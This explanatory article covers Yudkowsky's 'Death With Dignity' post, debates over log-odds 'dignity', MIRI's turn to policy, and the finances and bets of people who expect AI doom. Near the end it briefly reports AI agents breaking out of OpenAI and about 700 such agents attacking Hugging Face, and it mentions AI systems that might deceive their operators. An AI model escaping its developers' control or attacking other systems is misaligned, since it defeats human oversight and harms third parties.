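# Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI on living as if doom is likely

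## What did the "Death With Dignity" post say, and was it a joke?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has warned for about two decades that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. In 2000 he co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI spent most of its history on technical research into alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, and later turned to public advocacy. Its main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and the still more capable systems that would probably follow. People who debate this danger often cite their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is among the highest of the field's well-known figures.

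MIRI's leaders were gloomy long before 2022. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director the next year, saw only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose into double digits after the spirit of cooperation at a conference in Puerto Rico impressed him, then fell again as the politics soured and he lost faith in some of the people involved. By November 2021 MIRI was publishing long conversations in which Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". When asked how he would reassign the field's researchers, he said he didn't know and saw no way out through hard work alone.

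On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, the forum he founded for discussing how to reason well. The post drew more than 500 comments.

### What Yudkowsky argued

Yudkowsky began from the premise that humanity will not solve alignment in time. He wrote that MIRI had not solved it and that he expected nothing better from the other leading research programmes. Even if researchers learned to look inside an AI system and found signs that it might be planning to deceive its operators, he expected the project's managers to go ahead. He thought the evidence would be uncertain, competitors would be close behind, and nobody would know how to build a system without the problem.

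The post contains little argument for that premise, and nearly all the rest of it is advice to people who already share the premise, or something close to it. Yudkowsky published his reasons two months later, in a separate list of the ways he expected alignment to fail. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), took the strong reaction to a post with so few new arguments as a sign that many people were adopting Yudkowsky's belief because it was his. Garfinkel thought this a mistake, partly because Yudkowsky had been confident of catastrophe before, when as a young man he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, probably within a decade. One commenter replied that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, but conceded that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident.

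If the chance of survival is tiny, then, as Yudkowsky put it, "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". Few people are motivated by that, so he proposed that they aim instead, at least emotionally, to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would.

Yudkowsky defined a project's dignity as the amount it raises humanity's log odds of survival, which has little to do with the word's usual sense. One of his examples was Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks. Yudkowsky expected that work to fall short, but by his definition it still adds dignity, because a world in which somebody tried to detect the danger, and perhaps managed to warn the people in charge, is a little closer to surviving than one in which nobody tried.

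### The arithmetic of dignity

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, measured in bits when the base is 2. Adding one bit doubles the odds.

Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. One bit makes the odds 2 to 999, a chance of about 0.2%. Ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024, which gives 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. The bits are all the same size in log odds, but they buy very different amounts of probability:

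| Bits added to a 0.1% chance | Chance of survival | Gain from the latest bit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 20.4% | 9.0 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.7 |
| 11 | 67.2% | 16.6 |
| 15 | 97.0% | 2.8 |

The chance of survival, plotted against log odds, forms an S-shaped logistic curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. Its slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival, so it is about 250 times steeper at 50% than at 0.1%. Yudkowsky described Earth's prospects as being in the "basement" of the curve, meaning the flat stretch on the left.

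He also used the curve to explain his own effort. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked more like a 50% proposition, on the steep part of the curve, where a little progress raises the probability a lot. He had borrowed against his future to do it and partly burned himself out. Now he was taking some time off and trying "a little less hard". This reasoning depends on plain probability, though he measures dignity in bits of log odds. If he cared only about bits, exhausting himself would make just as much sense when survival was very unlikely. He seems to use log odds to keep himself working at all and plain probability to decide how hard to work, and he said something close to that in the comments.

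### The questions and answers

Most of the post is a dialogue with an imagined questioner, who begins by asking whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky called the idea ridiculous. Giving up doesn't improve the log odds of survival, so by his definition it earns no dignity. He also didn't think anyone should pretend not to mind dying.

The questioner then proposes a clever scheme for saving the world. It will almost certainly fail, but the questioner argues for acting as though it will work, since everyone dies anyway if it fails. Yudkowsky rejected this more firmly than anything else in the post. He argued that a person who assumes something false because the alternative is unbearable has stopped planning for the real world, and that people who do this once tend to do it again. If someone makes three convenient assumptions, each with an independent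 one-in-ten chance of being true, their plan makes sense in only one world out of a thousand and ignores the other 999.

His reasoning was that if humanity survives, it will be because some part of the gloomy model turns out to be wrong in a helpful direction, and nobody can say beforehand which part. People can prepare by having resources, working institutions and an accurate view of their position, so that they notice the luck and can use it. Those who have staked everything on one particular lucky break will probably be unprepared for a different one. He had made the same point in the November 2021 conversation, where he called such an event a "miracle" and said that preparing for an unknown one probably looks like trying to die with more dignity.

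This is a judgement about strategy, and he offered no historical cases to support it. One merit is that it doesn't depend much on his p(doom). As observed by one commenter who disagreed with him about half the time, the attitude suits someone who has judged the problem correctly and does little harm to someone who has not.

His answers about public behaviour rely on the same picture. He said people should not run through the streets wailing, but should have the breakdown in private or with a friend. Public panic associates the belief with people who look unable to control themselves, which would make it harder to persuade others to take an unexpected chance if one came along. He also said people should not lie to keep everyone calm. When hope appears, people will need to coordinate on whatever suddenly has to be done, and those who were told that all was well will be unprepared to help and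 will have no reason to trust whoever misled them. In the same passage he ruled out extreme and unethical acts because they would not save the world anyway.

The questioner's one good objection was that plain speech might itself drive some people to desperation. Yudkowsky granted that it might, but wrote that he had spent some time trying not to alarm people and that, like everything else he had tried, it had not particularly worked. He also thought there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt.

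*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, explains the psychology more briefly than Yudkowsky did. Someone who cares about survival and sees no decent chance of it is liable to do nothing. They could try to become someone who isn't paralysed by long odds, which is ideal but very hard. They could decide to believe that the odds are better, but beliefs are connected, so a false one about the odds will distort their predictions about AI and the decisions based on them. A third option, which does less damage, is to change the goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival.

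### Was it a joke?

Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, and in its dialogue a questioner asks whether all this is a joke. He answers "Why, of course!", then says it is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters really got that desperate. When the questioner asks which of the two to believe, he tells them to find out what is true. Just before this, he explains that people who might do something foolish because of the message should have an easy line of retreat, which the joke gave them.

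Many readers could not tell whether the post was a joke. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, replied to one of them in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both read and endorsed. He made clear that the jokes were the title and that last answer. The rest honestly stated Yudkowsky's view and a way of thinking that he found motivating and was suggesting to others who shared his pessimism. Phrases like "0%" were the kind of loose talk common in his writing.

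The post was also not MIRI policy. Bensinger pointed out that neither a high p(doom) nor a mental device for coping with one is a strategy. He wrote that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, did think humanity's chances were very low and would make decisions accordingly. But he denied that MIRI required its researchers to think in terms of dignity, had given up on reducing the risk, or would refuse to become more hopeful if things improved. He guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did because Yudkowsky and Soares had grown even gloomier and less sure which concrete actions would help, and so put more weight on candid conversation.

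Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%, and he had some data to support this. In 2021 he sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 responded. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021) describes the method. The five MIRI researchers who responded answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% on the question that concerns alignment most directly.

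Bensinger had asked them how likely it was that the future would be far worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. This is close to p(doom), but it could include a future in which people survive with little of what they might have had, and it would exclude a catastrophe caused by an AI system doing exactly what its owners want. He also asked about harm from humanity not doing enough technical safety research. He noted that someone could reasonably give a lower number for that question if they thought AI might go wrong even after an enormous research effort.

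The median of the five answers is 70% and the mean is 80%. Two of the five gave success less than a 5% chance and the other three gave it about one in three, so the claim that all of MIRI's researchers were near certain of doom was wrong. The answers support few other conclusions. Bensinger warned that the five might be much gloomier or more hopeful than their colleagues, and the answers were a year old by the time of the post, although he doubted that the range had moved much.

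Even so, MIRI's researchers were probably gloomier than their peers. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Bensinger looked at 19 safety and strategy researchers from five organisations, including MIRI. Only 11 of them put the chance of the harm from too little safety research above 10%. He had predicted that over 80% of such researchers would.

### Is it a way of giving up?

The best-known reply came from a commenter called AI_WAIFU, who opened with an obscenity and then accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument. AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the best action might be, making dignity the goal is emotionally "tantamount to giving up". People fight harder for a future they want than for a respectable defeat, AI_WAIFU argued, so the post would probably lead to "ineffective doomerism". The complaint was especially pointed because Yudkowsky had written a long and popular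 novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose hero refuses to accept death.

One reply compared the situation to that of someone who has spent his life trying to build a time machine. As evidence mounts that time travel is impossible, he can keep making plans that depend on it or work on something that is possible. The reply granted that knowing the true situation may hurt morale, but argued that it makes no sense to lie to keep spirits up in an intellectual struggle. This doesn't really address AI_WAIFU's comment, which was about what keeps people working. A person can accept that the odds are terrible and still find "dignity" a useless thing to work for.

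Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, read it that way. He said he loved both the post and the comment, because Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation. He advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked. Although he had just defended the post, he conceded that he would not recommend the dignity framing to everyone doing good work on the problem.

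The evidence of the post's effect on readers is anecdotal, and nobody counted the responses. One reader wrote that it had convinced him to try to solve alignment himself, and another that it had led them to reorient their whole life. Others said they had cried or planned to go drinking.

### Playing to your outs

A few days later, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) offered a replacement for the slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The phrase "play to your outs" comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safe, so it is better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them is coming, however unlikely that is.

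Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and objected only to the mindset. For most people, "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and redefining the phrase in terms of log odds won't change that. A card player chasing outs, the cards that could still win the game, is alert and engaged while knowing they are behind. Ladish also wanted to keep hope, though Yudkowsky had told people not to get their hopes up, and he argued that people can be hopeful even when the odds are long.

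Commenters on his post pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Nobody knows humanity's outs the way a card player knows what is in the deck, so a person who plays to the outs he can think of may ruin others he never noticed. Buying time looks like an out, for instance, but it is easy to invent ways of buying time that would do enormous harm. Another commenter imagined a hundred people each playing to their own outs and mostly getting in one another's way. On this view, "dignity" is the better word because it suggests caution.

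Ladish replied that finding real outs is hard but no harder than finding real ways to add dignity, and that the greater danger was too few people trying to make good plans. The day before, a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant message that all plans fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish accepted that the new slogan might encourage a few rash people, but thought such people tend to be bad at carrying out their plans. He was very confident that "dignity" was the wrong frame for him, but much less confident that "outs" was the right one for everybody.

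The most interesting defence of Yudkowsky's word "dignity" in that discussion was about choosing between plans, not about mood. Someone who believes the situation is nearly hopeless will see no chance of survival in either plan A or plan B, but may still have a clear idea of which is more dignified. If people can sense differences in dignity even when the differences in probability are too small for them to notice, "dignity" can help them choose where "outs" cannot. Whether they can is a question about human psychology, and nobody in the thread had evidence beyond introspection.

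### Are log odds the right unit?

One commenter objected that a person who tried to maximise log odds would make incoherent choices. For example, a coin flip that leaves humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives an average chance of 0.55%, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But the average of the two log odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%, so this person would choose the certain 0.5% and lower humanity's chances. By the same logic, they would sometimes avoid learning how bad things are, because the news could raise or lower their estimate and that spread lowers the average log odds.

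Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to gambling. You should refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling all your money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy if you expect further bets, even though the average outcome is a gain. Someone who took ten such bets would have about a 1 in 840 chance of avoiding bankruptcy. A gambler with many bets ahead does better by staking a fraction of the bankroll each time and aiming for steady proportional growth. He argued that work on survival is similar, as long as the opportunities ahead offer gains in log odds and none offers a large jump in probability. The commenter still objected that anyone who expected a run of such gains should already have raised their estimate of success. Yudkowsky's reply settles most of the dispute by treating the absolute probability of survival as the long-run goal and dignity as the goal to pursue in the short run, until humanity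 is off the bottom of the curve.

So log odds are a rule of thumb for when the chance of survival is near zero, and they can mislead. Another commenter noticed that counting in bits hides how much more some efforts help than others. If Yudkowsky's model is wrong and the real chance is somewhere near 50%, efforts that work in that case add far more probability than efforts that work only if he is right, so a person who is unsure should favour the first kind.

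Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, also supported the unit, though he disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words. He liked that log odds let people with very different expectations agree about the value of a piece of work. Suppose a research breakthrough cuts his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's estimate has halved while Yudkowsky's has barely changed, but in log odds of survival the change is about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning that the first digit is 3 is worth about 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten, and two people can agree on that even if they disagree completely about whether they will ever open the lock.

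## How do Yudkowsky and MIRI say they live and work with this expectation?

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky recommended an attitude but gave few details about how he and his colleagues live. Journalists and LessWrong readers kept asking, and he and Soares, now MIRI's president, have since answered questions about their savings, careers and peace of mind. MIRI, meanwhile, has dropped most of its old research and taken up public persuasion.

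### Money and careers

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that if anyone used today's methods to build an AI far more capable than humans, it would end up with goals nobody chose and would almost certainly kill everyone. On the book's website, in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, they say the belief "dramatically affects our priorities", and the evidence they give is mostly about careers. Soares left the tech industry in 2014 for a third of his previous salary, because the problem seemed important and few other people were working on it. Yudkowsky had started working on AI more than a decade earlier, at about twenty, and has continued ever since.

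Yudkowsky's first few years at MIRI don't really belong in that argument. He and his co-founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. He later decided this was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003.

Neither man pays into a 401(k), a tax-favoured retirement account that many American employees use. They add that this isn't very informative, because their investments and other things unconnected with MIRI have done well enough that they could retire tomorrow and be fine even if the world lasted into their old age.

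Soares said much the same about his 401(k) on a podcast in 2026, and Gioino (2026) reported the remark for Fortune in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Soares still has the account he opened at Google but stopped contributing about ten years ago. The article says that he doesn't save for retirement but leaves out that he already has enough to retire on. But being comfortable in 2025 doesn't explain why he stopped around 2016, unless he was already comfortable by then.

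On the book's website, the two authors also reject the suggestion that sincere believers would take out enormous loans. They write that "living in the shadow of annihilation doesn't have to make you stupid", and that it needn't stop anyone from resisting or living fully in whatever time they have.

Soares made a similar point on the podcast, citing C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". Lewis hoped that if the bomb came, people would be playing tennis rather than cowering under desks. Soares's version was "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties".

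### Staying sane

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. He usually replies that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it's not about him. He gave LessWrong readers a longer answer in late 2025, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. Raymond Arnold, another LessWrong writer, had asked him to write it. Yudkowsky warned several times that it would probably help almost nobody.

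Yudkowsky's oldest method comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad as doom approaches is a cliché, and he doesn't want to write that character or be him. He dates the habit to about age nine, when he decided that being a clever child would not turn him into Raistlin Majere, the bitter and brilliant wizard of the *Dragonlance* novels. He thinks many journalists expect him to play a similar role, the tortured soul, and he declines to do so.

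He also refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. He tells of someone who, years before deep learning, believed they were about to build AGI and, after talking to him, began agonising over having nearly destroyed the world. The overestimate bothered Yudkowsky less than the person's finding a new way to be the main character, which he thought would have been a mistake even if the danger had been real. He sides with President Truman, who lost patience when Robert Oppenheimer came to him full of remorse over the atomic bomb. After his own early attempts to speed up self-improving AI, Yudkowsky likewise reviewed what he had got wrong and changed how he reasoned, but made no great show of regret because he had work to do.

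Yudkowsky's remaining method is simply to decide to stay sane. He compares it to a trick he uses to get out of bed. He finds the place in his mind that holds his next action, puts in an image of himself getting up, and lets the image turn into movement. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't deceiving himself about what he will do. He handles doom the same way, by not keeping any mental script in which he does something stupid or dramatic as the end comes visibly closer. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that a breakdown would be only natural may be making it their default response.

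He distinguishes this from "hyperstition", a fashionable name for believing something in order to make it come true, which he regards as lying to oneself. In the 2022 post, he was equally hard on people who adopt convenient assumptions. It is hard to check from outside whether a person can keep a plan that feels like a prediction separate from an actual prediction, and Yudkowsky told readers who couldn't find anything like such a plan in their own minds to stop looking.

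He doesn't offer the method as a cure for distress. He allows that suffering may arise regardless of what a person expects, as the pain of touching a hot stove does. If someone behaves strangely because of a shortage of some neurotransmitter, he would try medication before clear thinking. But he calls behaving strangely because the world is ending "a skill issue", gamers' slang that he means as encouragement, since people can learn skills.

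Arnold replied that he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about AI and that Yudkowsky's advice to just not do that had helped. Another reader had no plans to go insane but was anxious about everyone dying. He had slept badly when his bedtime reading was *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, and slept well again once he stopped. He found nothing in the post to help with this kind of anxiety, and it does offer little, because Yudkowsky was writing about how to behave.

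Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong contributor, made the more basic objection that people may no longer know what a sane response would be, because the end of the world is so unlike anything they have prepared for. For instance, someone whose sense of purpose depends on leaving a lasting mark won't know what to do with their life if the world isn't going to last. Sotala concluded that staying sane also requires knowing what to do, and asked whether Yudkowsky had anything to say about that.

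Yudkowsky said, "Base plan: Stay still, die quietly." He added that this was already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thought of a better plan could use that instead.

The reply is flippant, but it does show that nobody has to break down for lack of a plan, because doing nothing is always possible and does no harm. It doesn't answer Sotala's question, as one commenter pointed out. He argued that sanity means continuing to act sensibly after absorbing the bad news, and asked whether Yudkowsky was still working for a good outcome and, if so, what the overall plan was. The closest answer is in what Yudkowsky and Soares have been telling the public and in what MIRI now does.

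### What they tell the public

Near the end of a March 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, Fridman asked Yudkowsky for his advice to young people. According to TwinMind's automatic summary of the recording, Yudkowsky told them "Don't expect it to be a long life" and advised them not to put their happiness into the far future. He also wanted them to be ready to help if he turned out to be wrong, and said he would go down fighting.

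Two and a half years later he was promoting the book, which has a very blunt title. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist. He conceded that the bluntness might put some readers off, but said someone "just has to say what's actually happening" and see how the world responds. He had already written in 2022 that trying not to alarm people hadn't worked, so this was more a continuation than a change of mind.

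By the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien (2026) sounded almost cheerful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, they gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked everyone to help. They then reviewed a year in which AI agents had broken out of OpenAI and hacked other companies.

On the podcast that Gioino covered, Soares also discussed the July 2026 attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said it gave him hope because it showed part of his argument in public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

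The host asked Soares whether he put the chance that humans would be gone in ten years above 50%. Soares said it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". He compared his confidence to that of someone who watches an amateur play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and is sure who will win without knowing which piece will give checkmate. But he also said he didn't think the outcome was inevitable and that he did everything he could to stop it. These statements are compatible if his estimate already allows for the chance that governments step in.

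Soares doesn't always advise others to leave the industry. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, contacted him a day or two before resigning in September 2026, Soares suggested that he consider organising his coworkers instead. Coxon quit anyway and wrote in a public post that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post brought Soares's warnings a wider audience, and Soares said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him.

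### From research to persuasion

MIRI lost confidence in its own research before it found anything to replace it. It had begun an ambitious, engineering-heavy alignment programme in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". MIRI scaled its research back and spent 2021 and 2022 mostly looking for better plans and arguing with other researchers about how bad the situation was. Yudkowsky wrote the "Death With Dignity" post during this period.

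MIRI changed direction in 2023, and its strategy update in early 2024 made policy the top priority. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Public communication would support the policy work, and research would probably rank below both.

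MIRI's leaders used to think a technical solution was much likelier than an international halt. They changed their minds partly because they had grown even less hopeful about technical work, and partly because the public took the danger more seriously than they had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article for TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, attended a Senate forum where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their p(doom).

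This was a modest amount of roughly the kind of luck that the 2022 post had told people to watch for. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts were very unlikely to save the world, but that every other plan he and his colleagues knew of was even less likely to. One colleague opposed the change in a dissent added to the update, arguing that in the medium and long term MIRI was better suited to research, and that it was more likely to influence laboratories and scientific advisers than to win substantial regulation within three years.

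MIRI has continued this work. Its technical governance team has drafted an international agreement and briefed officials, and Bourgon has testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In November 2026 MIRI began an advertising campaign called "Do Not Accept", with a video meant for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) was glad that MIRI was spending money on communication but thought the video would persuade few newcomers, because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill anyone. Another user thought the video was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

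### Budgeting for a world that may end

MIRI's finances look like those of a careful charity. It expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years, after spending about $5.6 million that year. It held most of its money in a broad mix of American and foreign stocks and bonds, and it could delay fundraising partly because the markets had done well that year. When a reader complained that the update published with these figures listed hardly any achievements, a member of the communications team replied that MIRI had spent the year "revving up", including hiring, setting up new teams and moving to a larger office.

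A year later the reserves were heading for $10 million. MIRI had spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and its central estimate for 2026 was $8 million, so two years of reserves would take $16 million. It set out to raise the missing $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years, with $1.6 million of that to come from a matching fund. MIRI said reserves of that size let it hire people and start long projects without constantly stopping to raise money.

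MIRI has no date in mind for doom, which makes all this easier to reconcile with expecting it. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI was unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human arriving within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, with one forecast of 52.

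For a rough budget calculation, suppose humanity has an even chance of lasting another ten years and the risk is the same every year. The annual risk is then about 6.7%, which gives the world an 87% chance of lasting two years, a 71% chance of lasting five, and a 12.5% chance of lasting thirty. Someone with those beliefs should expect to need a two-year reserve, but not a pension thirty years from now. Soares's figure for the next ten years was worse than even, and the risk may well grow as AI improves. But even if the chance of doom within the decade were 80%, the same method would give the world a 72% chance of lasting two years.

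Spending too slowly and spending too quickly are also not equally bad mistakes. If the world ends while MIRI has money in the bank, MIRI will have lost whatever good that money might have done sooner. If the money runs out first, MIRI will have to lay off the people it has just trained, perhaps just as governments start to listen.

The forecast depends on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies *if* anyone builds superintelligence, and MIRI now exists mainly to stop anyone from building it. An international halt would take years to negotiate and would then have to hold for much longer. By late 2025, MIRI's governance team had drafted an agreement but was only starting to work out which laws a country would have to pass first.

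## Should someone who expects doom borrow, spend or bet on it?

Some of Yudkowsky's critics, several of them economists, argue that if he expects AI to end the world soon, he should borrow money, spend it, and bet against people who expect the world to carry on. Yudkowsky has made such a bet, though only for $100.

### The bet with Bryan Caplan

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist would be dead after winning. The economist Bryan Caplan described such a bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). He sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

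The terms settle most doubtful cases in Caplan's favour. He wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, however badly things have otherwise gone. He also technically wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to destroy the world, because Yudkowsky bet on destruction by AI that nobody controls. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

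The agreement also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities". Yudkowsky explained the joke in the comments under Caplan's post. In 2016 he had bet that the AI program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president, and he lost several thousand dollars on each bet. Caplan had never lost a public bet, so Yudkowsky asked him to bet on the world's survival. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", although he noticed that surviving until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

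The economist Scott Sumner pointed out in the same comments that the bet is financially a loan. The money doubles in 13 years, which is a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of about 5.5% a year. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Whether a borrower should accept depends on p, their probability of doom by 2030, and on r, the real rate at which they discount future money. They receive $100 now and repay $200 with probability 1 − p. The repayment costs them 200(1 − p)/(1 + r)^13 in today's money, so the bet pays if

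p > 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

| Real discount rate | The bet pays if the chance of doom by 2030 is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

So a person who could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation should take the bet only if they think the chance of doom within 13 years is at least 35%. Someone with high-interest credit-card debt could come out ahead by taking the bet even if they didn't expect doom at all.

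This makes it hard to infer Yudkowsky's p(doom) from the bet, and the small stake makes it harder. One commenter mocked the idea of showing sincerity about the most important matters by betting "trivial sums of money". But a $100 bet doesn't prove that Yudkowsky was insincere either, and he had told everyone that he was partly joking. Another commenter thought the biggest uncertainty was whether the two men or their heirs would remember to settle the bet in 2030.

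A third commenter described an older bet that is closer to the claim in Yudkowsky's book. He said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky can expect to gain from this only if he puts the chance of both happening below 1%. But someone who thought nobody would ever build superintelligence could also take Yudkowsky's side.

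### Greg Colbourn's more expensive bets

Caplan says no one else accepted his offer for nine years. He then paid Greg Colbourn $250, as he reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030.

The odds are the same as Yudkowsky's but the deadline is much closer, so Colbourn is paying at least 19% a year above inflation. With a discount rate of 2%, he breaks even only if the chance of doom within four years is roughly 46%, or about 14% a year. Yudkowsky needed only about 3.3% a year in 2017. Caplan was pleased to double his money so much sooner, but he added that AI had advanced faster than most people expected, so pessimists should now think him more likely to lose than they did in 2017.

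Colbourn had already made a much larger bet, which Vasco Grilo described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation, a return of about 21% a year. Grilo, who put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, calculated that the bet would earn him more than a global stock fund as long as he received 60% of what Colbourn owed.

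Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to be fatal. But Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction fell slightly after the bet's deadline, so he expected to lose a little on the bet itself. Colbourn accepted anyway because he wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and because he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same money in 2028.

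One commenter argued that Colbourn would have done better to borrow 10,000 from an ordinary lender and pay back about 15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could only borrow against his cryptocurrency, at around 10% interest that might rise above 15%.

He was willing to bet up to $250,000, selling a rental house if necessary, but had trouble guaranteeing that he would pay. He had heard that a contract pledging the house probably wouldn't be enforceable. A third party could hold the money until the deadline, but then he couldn't use it.

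Guaranteeing repayment is a problem for any large end-of-the-world bet. A pessimist who receives $100 and sets aside $200 to guarantee repayment has less to spend than before the bet, and one who sets nothing aside is asking the optimist for a lot of trust. Several of Grilo's commenters credited Yudkowsky with a version of this point, and one of them told Colbourn to give his own money straight to PauseAI instead of locking up twice as much. Colbourn answered that he was keeping about half his money for the long term anyway, because he gave humanity about an even chance of surviving beyond five years. That seems right for him, since savings meant for a future in which he survives can also back a bet that he only has to pay in that future. But it wouldn't help someone who was nearly sure of doom and had no reason to keep such savings.

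### Could an honest pessimist get a large loan?

Caplan ended his 2026 post by saying that he had never met anyone who expected AI doom and claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. If people who expect doom took their own view seriously, he wrote, "they obviously would so borrow".

On their book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky answer a similar question about huge thirty-year loans. They say no bank would lend to them if they explained that they would spend the money on warning the world or on luxuries, and that they didn't need a repayment plan because they expected to be dead. They refuse to invent a business plan and lie about repaying. They also think people who suggest such schemes usually don't understand investment and haven't considered whether they would make these bets themselves if they held the same beliefs.

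They are right about the loan they describe. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 essay about AI and interest rates, made the same point more soberly. Nobody offers unsecured loans for personal spending or donations with most of the repayment due after 15 years or more, because most people who wanted to borrow on those terms would default. Some student loans come close, but they only help people who want more education.

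Mortgages are a better test, since banks do make thirty-year loans to people who may not live that long. Banks look for a borrower with a steady income and a house they can sell if the payments stop, and they don't particularly care about the borrower's views on AI. Someone who intends to keep paying as long as the bank exists doesn't have to lie to get the loan. Homeowners can often borrow against their house and spend the money on something else.

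Suppose a homeowner borrows $300,000 at 6% for thirty years. The payments are about $1,800 a month, starting immediately. If the world ends after ten years, the borrower will have paid about $216,000 and will still owe about $251,000, because the early payments are mostly interest. The borrower will have gained about $84,000, much less than the full $300,000. If the world doesn't end, the borrower will pay a total of about $648,000 and could lose the house if their income stops.

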